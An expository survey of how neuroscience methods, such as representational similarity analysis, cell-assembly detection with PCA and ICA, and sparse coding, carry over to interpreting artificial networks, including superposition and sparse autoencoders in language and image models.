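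In artificial networks, researchers can also inspect the connections that read out a layer. *Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task* compared these connections with a decoder that detected image changes from mouse recordings. Neurons whose responses differed more between changed and repeated images had larger weights in the decoder (a correlation of 0.65). In network models of the task, the hidden units whose responses differed most also had the largest weights to the output. The decoder's weights came from the researchers' analysis, but the output weights were part of the network and determined its answer.

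### Comparing the distances between patterns

A decoder's results depend on which labels the researcher chooses to decode. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead identifies which stimuli produce similar responses across a population. The researcher measures the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli, then compares the table of distances with one from another population. The populations can have different numbers of neurons or units, and the researcher doesn't have to match individual neurons to units.

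In the first table of activity, near the beginning, the red apple produced firing rates of 42 and 18 in the two neurons, and the green apple produced 35 and 4. The distance between these two points is √(7² + 14²), or about 15.7. The other distances between the three images can be calculated the same way.

| Pair of images | Distance between neural responses | Distance between hidden-unit responses |
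|---|---|---|
| Red apple, green apple | 15.7 | 1.42 |
| Red apple, red car | 31.1 | 2.16 |
| Green apple, red car | 28.8 | 1.34 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.54. Correlation ignores their different scales, so it is below 1 only because the distances follow different patterns. For the neurons, the two apples are the closest pair, while for the hidden units, the green apple is slightly closer to the car than to the other apple. Three distances are far too few for a proper comparison, whereas an experiment with 92 images gives 4,186 distances. Researchers often use measures other than straight-line distance, such as one minus the correlation between two patterns.

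One of the tables can come from a hypothesis instead of a recording. *Differential weighting of information during aloud and silent reading* compared patterns of brain activity with tables based on the appearance, spelling, sound, meaning and pronunciation of words. The patterns held more information about appearance, sound and pronunciation when people read aloud, and more about spelling when they read silently.

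Researchers can also compare a population's activity at different times. Bayones and colleagues describe a study of monkeys that had to remember the frequency of a vibration on the skin. The researchers measured the similarity of two activity patterns by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for patterns at right angles. The population's pattern kept changing during the delay, but information about the frequency persisted. A decoder fitted at one moment may therefore fail at another, even though the information is still there.

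### Hidden agreement between networks

A low RSA score shows that two populations arrange their responses differently. Superposition can produce low scores even for networks that represent exactly the same features. For example, two networks that each encode red, green and blue with only two units may arrange their responses to those colors differently.

| Colour | Activations in network 1 | Activations in network 2 |
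|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Green | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Blue | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

If only one colour appears at a time, both networks identify it perfectly. The largest distance between colours is 2 in both networks, but it separates red from green in network 1 and red from blue in network 2. The other distances are all 1.41. The correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.5, so by this analysis the networks disagree, even though they differ only in how they fit three features into two units. With three units each, both networks could put the colours at right angles, and all the distances would be equal.

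Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved a general version of this result. They modelled a layer's activations as y = Az, where z lists the values of the features and each column of the matrix A is one feature's direction. The similarity between the responses to two inputs is then

yᵢ·yⱼ = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ

The matrix AᵀA records how much the features' directions overlap. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are many inputs, the RSA score of two networks with the same features depends only on how similar their overlap matrices are. If the directions in both networks are random, with m units and n features, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n). Two networks that encode the same 1,000 features in 100 units each would score only about 0.09. In simulations, some pairs of networks with identical features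 scored lower than pairs that shared only some of their features but compressed them less. RSA can therefore misrank pairs of networks by how many features they share.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found a similar problem with methods that match individual units. If each unit in one network encodes a single feature and each unit in another mixes three equally, the best match between units has a correlation of only 1/√3, or 0.58. They trained pairs of small networks to encode 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights but arranged their shared features differently.

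Both groups tried to recover the agreement by separating the features with sparse autoencoders before comparing the networks. In Longon and colleagues' small networks, this greatly improved the match for the pairs with 16 and 32 units but worsened it for the pair with 8, which shared fewer features. In image-recognition networks, the match improved in both layers they tested of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, an older type of network, but worsened in a middle layer of ResNet50. Liu and colleagues compared pretrained vision models by how well a linear decoder could predict one model's activations from the other's. For most pairs of models and layers, the predictions were better when the decoder used sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations.

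Longon and colleagues used the two networks' activations to predict people's fMRI responses to photographs. In one person, replacing the activations with sparse features also raised the accuracy of these predictions, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer. The results for three other people were similar.

Superposition is a plausible explanation for these gains, but not the only one. As Longon and colleagues acknowledge, a sparse autoencoder might construct new features that happen to predict well instead of recovering those the network uses. Their comparison with untrained autoencoders shows that the larger number of features can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues' estimate of how far scores should fall also assumes that networks arrange their features independently. Networks with similar designs and training may arrange them similarly, and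 superposition would then hide less of their agreement.

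## Finding groups of units that are active together

Neuroscientists can find cell assemblies from neural activity alone, by looking for neurons that fire together more often than expected by chance. This requires neither the set of stimuli needed for a stimulus search nor the labels needed for a decoder. They can then investigate what drives the assemblies they find.

Nobody can test every possible group, because 100 neurons can form 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) groups. Quaglio, Rostami and colleagues (2018) explain in *Methods for identification of spike patterns in massively parallel spike trains* that even counting how often each pattern occurs would take too much computing, and that so many statistical tests would produce a very large number of false positives. A common way around this is to start from the correlations between pairs of neurons.

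### The limit for independent neurons

Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011), in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, describe a method that neuroscientists still use widely. The researcher divides a recording into short time bins, often 10 to 30 milliseconds long, and counts each neuron's spikes in each bin. To stop busy neurons from dominating, they standardise the counts:

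z = (count − neuron's mean count) / neuron's standard deviation

After standardising each neuron's activity, researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of neurons and apply principal component analysis to the resulting matrix. Each principal component has an eigenvalue, which is the variance of the activity along that component. Every standardised neuron has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues average 1. When several neurons fire together, one eigenvalue rises above 1 and others fall below it.

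Independent neurons also have small correlations by chance, which spread the eigenvalues out. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about random matrices, gives the upper limit of this spread for n independent neurons and B bins:

λ_max = (1 + √(n/B))²

For 50 neurons and 5,000 bins, the upper limit is (1 + √(50/5000))² = 1.1² = 1.21, and the lower limit is (1 − √(50/5000))² = 0.9² = 0.81. With only 500 bins, the upper limit would rise to 1.73, and weak assemblies would be harder to detect.

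Suppose five of the 50 neurons form an assembly. Each pair of members has a correlation of 0.2, and all other correlations are zero. One eigenvalue is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, four are 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the remaining 45 are 1. The single eigenvalue above 1.21 indicates one assembly, and the number of eigenvalues outside the two limits, five, equals the number of members. If the correlations were only 0.1, the eigenvalues would be 1.4 and 0.9, so the method would still detect the assembly but would miscount its members. A lone pair of neurons would need a correlation above 0.21 to exceed the upper limit, so the method can detect weaker correlations in larger groups.

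Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues tested whether the number of eigenvalues above the limit matches the number of assemblies. They simulated 40 neurons over 8,000 bins, with an average of one spike per bin, and had assemblies of four neurons fire together in 0.5 per cent of the bins. The two numbers matched for one to ten assemblies, as long as the members fired at least five spikes in those bins. When they fired fewer, the method found too few assemblies.

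### Separating assemblies that share neurons

Principal components must be at right angles, but the patterns of two assemblies that share a neuron are not. Suppose assembly A contains neurons 1, 2 and 3, assembly B contains neurons 3, 4 and 5, and the two are equally active at independent times. After standardisation, the weights are as follows.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
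|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly A | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembly B | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| First principal component | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Second principal component | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first component is the sum of the two assemblies and the second is their difference, so neither follows a single assembly. The components still span the same plane as the assemblies, because half their sum gives A and half their difference gives B. Independent component analysis (ICA) can find these combinations. It treats the activity as a sum of patterns, each with its own independent time course, and relies on the fact that a mixture of independent signals has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves do.

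The 2011 method separated overlapping assemblies by clustering the neurons. *Detecting cell assemblies in large neuronal populations* (Lopes-dos-Santos, Ribeiro and Tort, 2013) combined principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA) in the framework that later studies use. The sign of an ICA pattern is arbitrary, so *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* (2025) makes the largest weight positive. It counts a neuron as a member if its absolute weight exceeds a threshold calculated from the data.

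To follow an assembly with weights v over time, the researcher calculates its activation strength in each bin:

S = (Σ vᵢzᵢ)² − Σ vᵢ²zᵢ²

Subtracting the second sum removes what each neuron contributes by itself and leaves only the products of pairs. For example, suppose an assembly has four neurons, each with a weight of 0.5. If all four are 2 standard deviations above their means, S = 16 − 4 = 12. If one is 8 standard deviations above its mean and the other three are at their means, S = 16 − 16 = 0. The weighted sum is 4 in both cases, but the neurons are active together only in the first.

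Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues applied their 2011 method to 14 neurons from the hippocampus and 42 from the touch area of the cortex, recorded for about two minutes while a rat explored a new object. They found three assemblies, two of which included neurons from both areas. In a recording from sleep, one component mixed two assemblies that the full method separated.

### Assemblies with time lags

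This method only detects neurons that are active in the same bin. It would miss an assembly in which one neuron always fires 100 milliseconds after another, unless the bins were wide enough to contain both spikes.

Russo and Durstewitz (2017), in *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations*, test every pair of neurons at many lags. If neuron A fires in 200 of 10,000 bins and neuron B in 300, we would expect 200 × 300 / 10,000 = 6 coincidences by chance at any given lag. If B fires two bins after A 30 times, the two neurons probably belong to the same assembly. However, coincidences also become more common at every lag if both neurons fire faster when the animal is alert. The method therefore compares the count at each lag with the count at the opposite lag (here, B firing two bins before A), because slow changes in firing rate affect both counts about equally.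 This comparison would miss a pair in which each neuron follows the other equally often at the same lag.

The algorithm then treats each significant pair as a single unit, tests it against the other neurons, and keeps adding neurons until no significant relation remains. It repeats the search with different bin widths, because some assemblies are precise to a few milliseconds and others are joint changes in firing rate that last a second. In simulations with 50 neurons, it recovered all five kinds of assembly that the researchers had inserted and wrongly assigned only about 0.5 per cent of neurons.

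In recordings from rats, the assemblies' timing differed between brain areas. In the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, most had a precision of 15 to 50 milliseconds. Those in the anterior cingulate cortex, which tracks the structure of a task, mostly spanned 120 to 700 milliseconds. The hippocampus had both kinds, but the slower ones appeared only when the rats performed a demanding memory task. A researcher who used a single bin width would have missed some of these assemblies.

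### Different algorithms, different groups

Neuroscientists often record large populations of neurons with calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein makes neurons glow after they spike. Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill (2018), in *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data*, tested eight variants of algorithms for detecting assemblies (groups of neurons that are active together) on such data. They began with simulations, typically of 469 neurons with ten assemblies of about 16 neurons each. Some algorithms recovered the assemblies almost perfectly, while others found far too many.

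One reason was the Marchenko–Pastur limit, which assumes that each measurement is independent of the last. The glow fades slowly, so a bright neuron is usually still bright at the next measurement. This makes large chance correlations more common, and unrelated neurons can pass the limit. A safer approach is to shift each neuron's recording by a random amount, moving the part that runs off the end back to the beginning. These circular shifts preserve each neuron's slow changes but destroy its relation to the others. The researchers repeated this 500 times and used the resulting eigenvalues as the baseline. One algorithm that had performed poorly with the Marchenko–Pastur limit did much better with this baseline.

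Mölter and colleagues then analysed 160 neurons in the optic tectum, the main visual area of a zebrafish's brain. The fish saw spots at 11 positions, 20 times each. Three of the spots evoked weak, overlapping responses, so the researchers expected 8 to 11 assemblies.

| Algorithm | Assemblies found |
|---|---|
| Clustering of similar moments on a graph | 8 |
| ICA, circular shifts | 5 |
| ICA, Marchenko–Pastur limit with extra tests | 2 |
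| Promax (another way to rotate the components), circular shifts | 5 |
| Promax, Marchenko–Pastur limit | 16 |
| Singular value decomposition of similar moments | 5 |
| Clustering of representative activity patterns | 1 |
| Search for frequently repeated sets of neurons | 27 |

All eight algorithms analysed the same recording. Graph clustering, which compares whole patterns of activity at different moments, came closest to the neurons' average responses to the spots, but it took 10 to 1,000 times as long as the other algorithms. ICA with circular shifts came less close, although it had been among the best methods in the simulations, so good performance on simulated data doesn't guarantee good performance on a real recording. An assembly that matches none of the spots could still be real, because the tectum is also active between stimuli. The number of assemblies that a single algorithm finds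 is weak evidence of how many there are.

### Matching a group to stimuli

A researcher can treat an assembly's activation strength like the response of a single neuron. They can average it for each stimulus to get a tuning curve, map it against the animal's position, or average the stimuli that came just before its strongest activations. Russo and Durstewitz found an assembly in the anterior cingulate cortex whose activity differed between left and right lever presses. Some of the precise hippocampal assemblies were active in one place, while some slower ones were active whenever the rat received a reward, wherever it was. Individual neurons were not always most active in the same place as their assembly, so the tuning of single neurons may not show what the group responds to.

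Like decoding, this matching needs held-out data. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues warn that an assembly will probably look more active in the period used to find it than in any other, so comparing that period with others is unfair.

Neurons can also fire together just because they respond to the same stimulus. In *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns*, Atencio and colleagues (2018) played ten-minute stretches of constantly changing sound, looked for ensembles with principal component analysis, and mapped each neuron's receptive field with spike-triggered averages. When stimuli are repeated, researchers can subtract each neuron's average response and look for correlations in what remains.

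Most artificial networks respond identically each time they receive the same input, so subtracting a unit's average response to that input leaves nothing. All correlations between their hidden units therefore come from differences between inputs. If every photograph of a sheep also shows grass, the units for sheep and the units for grass will look like one group.

### From spikes to activations

Several of these algorithms require a definition of when a unit is active. A neuron is active when it spikes, but a hidden unit outputs a real number at every step, so the researcher has to choose a threshold. Principal and independent component analysis don't need one, because they use each unit's deviation from its mean. The activation strength is also ambiguous, because four units that are all 2 standard deviations below their means score 12, the same as four that are equally far above. This matters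 little for sparse spikes, since a count can't fall far below a mean that is already close to zero. But many hidden units can take strongly negative values, and whether these count as activity depends on what zero and the sign mean for the unit.

The methods also need enough samples. The Marchenko–Pastur limit is only reliable when there are more bins than neurons. For a layer of 4,096 hidden units, the limit would be 3.63 with 5,000 tokens of text, so only strongly correlated groups would pass it. With a million tokens, it would fall to 1.13. But neighbouring tokens share much of their context, just as successive calcium measurements share much of their fluorescence, so circular shifts would again be safer than the Marchenko–Pastur limit.

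In its standard form, the method can't find more groups than there are units. With 50 units, the eigenvalues add up to 50, so at most 41 of them can exceed 1.21. Separating the features of a layer in superposition therefore requires learning a set of more features than units, as a sparse autoencoder does.

### Ensembles in a spiking image network

Some artificial networks have units that spike, which makes them easier to compare with neurons. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studied a network with 16 spiking layers that classified small photographs into 100 categories with 72 per cent accuracy. The network processed each image over four time steps, so 10,000 test images gave each unit a sequence of 40,000 steps, each with or without a spike. The researchers analysed about 7,500 to 9,000 units per layer, excluding nearly silent ones.

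For each unit A in one layer and each unit B in the next, they calculated the spike time tiling coefficient:

½ × [(P_A − T_B) / (1 − P_A T_B) + (P_B − T_A) / (1 − P_B T_A)]

P_A is the share of A's spikes that coincide with a spike from B, and T_B is the share of time steps in which B spikes. If the units are independent, these shares are about equal and the coefficient is close to zero. The researchers compared each coefficient with those from 150 circular shifts and counted a pair as significant if its coefficient was more than four standard deviations above the average for the shifts. A unit's ensemble is all the units in the previous layer with which it has a significant positive correlation.

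About 7.8 per cent of unit pairs were significantly correlated between the first two layers, 7 per cent between two middle layers and 13.9 per cent between the last two. Most of these correlations were weak, but the number of members of a unit's ensemble that spiked together predicted whether the unit would spike. Its firing probability stayed low until many members were active, then rose steeply, much like a ReLU. The rise typically began only in the strongest 8 per cent of joint events, when about 16 per cent of the ensemble was active. The identity of the active members added little to the prediction.

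These rare, strong events also carried most of the information about the image. The researchers looked at the 20% of units in the last layer that were most informative about the image's category. When more of the ensemble of one of these units was active, the image was more likely to belong to that unit's preferred category or a similar one.

They found the same kind of curve in the primary visual cortex of five mice, relating neurons in layers 2 and 3 to their ensembles in layer 4, which supplies much of their input. The rise again began in the strongest 8 per cent of events, but with about 33 per cent of the ensemble active, compared with 13 per cent in an earlier analysis by the same group. The comparison covers only neurons with suitable curves, and the requirement for a steep enough slope alone excluded an average of 58 per cent of the mouse neurons. Many of the network's units also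 fitted the curve poorly. In one check, 5,946 units in the middle pair of layers failed the criterion, compared with 11 in the last pair.

Part of the result follows from how the researchers chose the ensembles. Every member of a unit's ensemble correlates positively with that unit, so the unit is bound to fire more when more members are active. The selection doesn't guarantee a threshold or a steep rise, so the shape of the curve is the more interesting finding. The curves were stable across four batches of images, but the researchers had used all four to define the ensembles, so this stability is not an independent test.

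As a control, they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. In the early and middle layers, the share of unit pairs with significant correlations hardly changed, but the characteristic response curves disappeared. The deeper layers no longer formed coherent ensembles. A large number of significant correlations therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything, since overlapping inputs can produce them in a shuffled network too. The loss of the response curves is better evidence that training shapes the ensembles, but shuffling also left far fewer units active, which may explain some of the difference.

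*Rare Events, Real Signals* acknowledges several other limits. The researchers had tried the approach on only a few spiking networks and had not yet examined how the choice of four time steps affects the correlations. They also had not changed the ensembles' activity to see whether it causes the response. A unit's ensemble can include units with no direct connection to it, and in the last pair of layers these units contributed about as much as the connected ones.

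### Functional networks in language models

Neuroscientists also use ICA on fMRI recordings to find "functional networks", sets of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied it to three language models. They treated each token as a moment in the scanner and each unit as a voxel. The units were the outputs of the feedforward modules in every layer, 9,216 in all for OpenAI's early model GPT-2. For each pattern that ICA found, the researchers kept only the units with large weights. They chose the number of patterns themselves, so it isn't evidence of how many groups a model has.

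To test whether the groups recur, the researchers extracted ten groups from 100 pooled texts and compared them with groups from 100 other texts analysed one at a time. They counted two groups as similar if their overlap, the number of shared units divided by the number in at least one of the groups, exceeded 0.2. Two groups of 30 units that share ten are exactly at this threshold. Across four kinds of text, the matches totalled 2,716 for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 for ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of the three models. The researchers suggest that larger models spread their processing across more groups than ten patterns from a short text can capture. The counts fit that explanation, but also the possibility that larger models have less stable groups.

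The researchers then masked, or ablated, the groups. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy after training on each task. The ten groups together contain less than 2 per cent of the model's units.

| Task | Nothing masked | Random 15% of units masked | Ten groups masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Sentiment of a film review | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
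| Whether two questions mean the same | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |

The groups differed greatly in importance. On the news task, masking a group of 36 units lowered accuracy to 57.5 per cent, while masking a group of 37 units left it at 85.4 per cent.

In the larger models, masking ten groups caused a general breakdown. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 84.4 per cent to zero in Qwen and from 93.9 to 14.2 per cent in ChatGLM. Guessing between positive and negative would give about 50 per cent, so the models had mostly stopped producing usable answers. These groups are clearly important, but the result doesn't show that they specialise in any task. ICA may also have picked out outlier units, as a localizer can. Masking other units with equally large outputs would therefore be a fairer control than masking random ones.

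In the opposite test, the researchers masked every unit outside the groups. The table gives GPT-2's results on the news task.

| Groups extracted | Units kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 68.5% |
| 64 | 394 | 70.4% |
| 128 | 830 | 84.6% |
| 256 | 1,281 | 86.0% |
| 512 | 1,606 | 86.1% |

GPT-2 performed almost as well with 830 of its units (9 per cent) as with all of them. Ten groups were far too few for the larger models. Qwen scored 0.9 per cent on film reviews with the 914 units from ten groups, and 82 per cent with the 4,592 units from 64 groups. The researchers conclude that about 10 per cent of a model's units are enough for acceptable performance. To know how much of this is due to ICA, we would also need to see how the models perform with the same numbers of randomly chosen units.

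### Recognising related models

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use these groups to check whether one language model derives from another. They give both models the same ten texts and extract 64 groups from each model. They average the activations of each group's units at every token, which gives one time course per group. They then calculate the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other, average each pair's correlation over the texts, and use the highest average as the score. Because the method compares time courses rather than individual units, the models can have different numbers of units.

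| Models compared | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B and its chat version | Further training | 0.95 |
| LLaMA 2 7B chat and Llemma 7B | Same base model, extensive further training | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 2 7B chat and Vicuna 7B | Same base model, little further training | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B | Weights reused in a deeper network | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B | Same family, different size | 0.46 |
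| Qwen2.5 7B and LLaMA 3 8B | Unrelated | 0.38 |
| LLaMA 2 7B chat and Amber | Same design, trained separately | 0.30 |

Reordering a model's units to disguise it barely changed the score. Models that lost half their parameters still scored at least 0.50 against the originals. Related models generally scored higher than unrelated ones, but the gap between 0.46 and 0.38 is small. The score is also the highest of 4,096 correlations, so even unrelated models will usually score above zero. Liu, Ning and colleagues therefore also check for agreement across most of the texts before concluding that two models share an origin.

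## Sparse features that share the same units

A list of member units describes a group well when each unit belongs to only a few groups. It stops being useful when a layer represents more features than it has units. In the drawing exercise near the beginning, two units represented amounts of red, green and blue, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for red, (−1/2, √3/2) for green and (−1/2, −√3/2) for blue. Green and blue each use both units with weights of the same size, so their member lists are identical, and only the sign of the second unit's weight distinguishes them. To describe such features, researchers need the full direction of each one, so they have to find more directions than there are units.

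### Reading three features from two units

If we already know the three directions, we can estimate the amount of each colour by taking the dot product of the activations with that colour's direction and replacing negative results with zero. A ReLU unit in the next layer could do the same.

| Active features | Activations | Dot products (red, green, blue) | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
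| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the other two dot products are negative and the cut-off removes them, so the estimate is exact. If two are equally active, each cancels half of the other, so both come out at half strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that three equally active features produce the same activations as none, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart. The estimate can also be wrong when the amounts are unequal. In an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), amounts of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0.

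The readout therefore works well only if features rarely coincide. Shi and colleagues calculate how well it works in an even smaller case, a single unit whose activation is one feature minus another. If each feature is independently present in 1 per cent of inputs, the readout with a cut-off explains 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best weighted sum without a cut-off explains only 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

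Overlap is less of a problem in wider layers. For n directions of length 1 in a layer of m units, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least n(n − m)/m, counting each pair twice. For the three colours, this minimum is 1.5, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves. For 1,000 features in 100 units, the minimum is 9,000 spread over 999,000 squared dot products, so a typical overlap can be as small as 0.09, compared with 0.5 for the colours.

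Principal component analysis can't find the three directions. Its components are at right angles, so a plane can contain only two of them, and each responds to at least two of the colours. If the colours appear one at a time, equally often and in similar amounts, the variance is the same in every direction and the choice of axes is arbitrary. Standard independent component analysis also fails, because it can't find more patterns than there are units.

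### From visual cortex to sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding doesn't have this limit. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), used it to ask why simple cells in V1 have the receptive fields they do. They modelled each small patch I of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ, called basis functions, and minimised

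Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term sums the squared errors over all pixels. The second is larger when activity is spread over many coefficients aᵢ than when it is concentrated in a few. S can be the absolute value, for example, and λ sets how much sparseness counts. For each patch, the program finds the best coefficients and then adjusts the basis functions slightly.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten landscape photographs. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the basis functions were small, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. The learned functions were less elongated, however, averaging 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. The principal components of such patches were spread over the whole patch, and most resembled no known receptive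 field in the cortex. Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images built from overlapping Gabor functions, and it recovered those functions. Sparseness and accurate reconstruction are therefore enough to produce receptive fields like those of simple cells, though the cortex may acquire them in some other way.

The basis functions can overlap, and there can be more of them than the data has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined this case further in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. When basis functions overlap, the program has to find the coefficients together, repeatedly correcting each one for the others. For one unit each of red and green, the first estimates are 1/2 each. Every unit of green lowers the dot product for red by 1/2, so a better estimate for red is 1/2 + green/2. Likewise, a better estimate for green is 1/2 + red/2. Repeating this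 correction gives 3/4, then 7/8, and eventually the correct value of 1. The estimate for blue stays at zero as long as amounts can't be negative. (This leaves out the small effect of the sparseness term.) The activations therefore contained the correct amounts, but the single dot product failed to extract them.

Researchers later applied sparse coding to the vectors that represent words in language software. One test is the word intrusion task, in which people see a list such as "one, two, three, elephant" and pick the word that doesn't belong. The other words are the top examples for one dimension of the vectors, so if people can spot the intruder, that dimension has a recognizable meaning. *From superposition to sparse codes* cites a 2015 study by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues in which people's accuracy rose from 57 per cent for the original dimensions to 71 per cent for sparse ones.

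In Olshausen and Field's model, pixels were the data and the neurons' activity supplied the sparse coefficients. *Scaling Monosemanticity* applies the method to hidden units, so the units' activations become the data and the features are the sparse factors that explain them.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Correcting the coefficients step by step takes too long for the millions of tokens in a typical dataset. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single calculation. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give the usual form. The encoder turns a layer's activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations:

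z = ReLU(W x + b)

The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the features' directions d₁ to d_D:

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Training adjusts the weights W, the constants b and the directions to minimise the loss:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this term prevents the encoder from producing a tidy list of features that has lost the layer's information. When there are more features than units, countless combinations of features can rebuild the activations perfectly, and the second term favours those with little total activity. The penalty for pure green, at (−1/2, √3/2), is λ with a feature in the green direction, but (1/2 + √3/2) × λ, or about 1.37λ, with features along the two units' axes. Researchers usually keep each direction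 at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the features' activity and lengthening their directions.

The penalty also makes the estimates too low. If one feature is present in amount t, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z = t − λ/2. Some newer designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

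Researchers interpret a feature as they would a unit, by looking at the examples that activate it most. A person or a language model describes what these examples have in common, such as "text in French", and checks whether the description predicts the feature's activation on new text. The problems with top examples apply to features too, so the check should include passages that activate the feature weakly or not at all. Shi and colleagues stress that even an accurate description doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

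A sparse autoencoder can also help to estimate how much superposition a layer has. Bereska and colleagues calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total feature activation and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

F = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives the number of features per unit, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. In small networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the actual superposition. In networks compiled or trained for simple algorithmic tasks, it gave no more than about one feature per unit, so compressing a network does not always produce superposition. For other networks, the accuracy of the result depends on the quality of the autoencoder's features.

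### Directions in image networks and brain recordings

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested whether directions are easier to interpret than single units. They scored each direction by the visual similarity of its five most exciting images, which they measured using another image network. To check this measure, they showed people the images that most excited a unit and asked which of two new images would also excite it, then compared the people's choices with the measure's. Agreement was moderate, with an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.71, and was good only for early layers, so Klindt and colleagues concentrated on 256 units in an early layer of ResNet50.

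They looked for directions with several methods, including principal component analysis, independent component analysis and a sparse autoencoder. The best was K-means, which sorts the layer's activation patterns into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. It is an extreme kind of sparse code, because each image belongs to exactly one cluster. The K-means directions scored higher than both single units and the best sparse autoencoder, averaging −0.0159 against the autoencoder's −0.0188 (arbitrary units, higher is better).

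Klindt and colleagues also added together the activations of every pair of units. Most sums scored worse than the better unit of the pair, but many scored higher than either unit. Correlated units tended to combine better, but some uncorrelated pairs also combined very well, and a search for units that are active together would miss them.

Next, they applied the same procedure to three sets of brain recordings:

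| Recording | Stimuli | What the clusters showed |
|---|---|---|
| 449 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex | 1,379 images of faces and objects | Clear preferences, such as faces, keyboard keys and round objects |
| 159 neurons in a macaque face area | 2,100 images of faces | Closer match than single neurons to separate factors learned by a network |
| fMRI of eight people | 9,000 to 10,000 photographs each | Better transfer than single voxels between people and between sessions |

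In all three cases, the clusters were easier to interpret than single neurons, sites or voxels. The face-area result is surprising because individual cells had matched such factors well in an earlier analysis of the same neurons.

Klindt and colleagues consider the results consistent with superposition, but other explanations remain. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles to each other, rotated by 45 degrees relative to the units. Both units then respond to both features, so the features' directions are easier to interpret than the units, even though the features don't overlap. In brain recordings, combining many noisy neurons or voxels also cancels some of the noise, which might partly explain the better transfer between sessions. In the image network, the clusters scored higher than the units even before training, so the gap alone is not evidence of learning.

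### Sparse codes in neuroscience

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theory that covers brains and artificial networks. An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes*, describes the theory's three steps in detail. The first step relies on a theorem about networks trained to classify images. Under certain assumptions, such a network's activations y depend linearly on the variables z that generated the images, so that y = Φz for some matrix Φ. For example, a network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball approximately add up to its activations for a picture of both.

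The second step recovers z with sparse coding. A result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives the number of units M needed for N features when at most K are active at once:

M > constant × K log(N/K)

For a million features with 100 active at a time, K log(N/K) is about 920, so a layer of a few thousand units might be enough. This result assumes that Φ is known, but sparse coding has to learn it. The third step tests whether people can interpret the recovered features, because nobody can compare them with the true ones.

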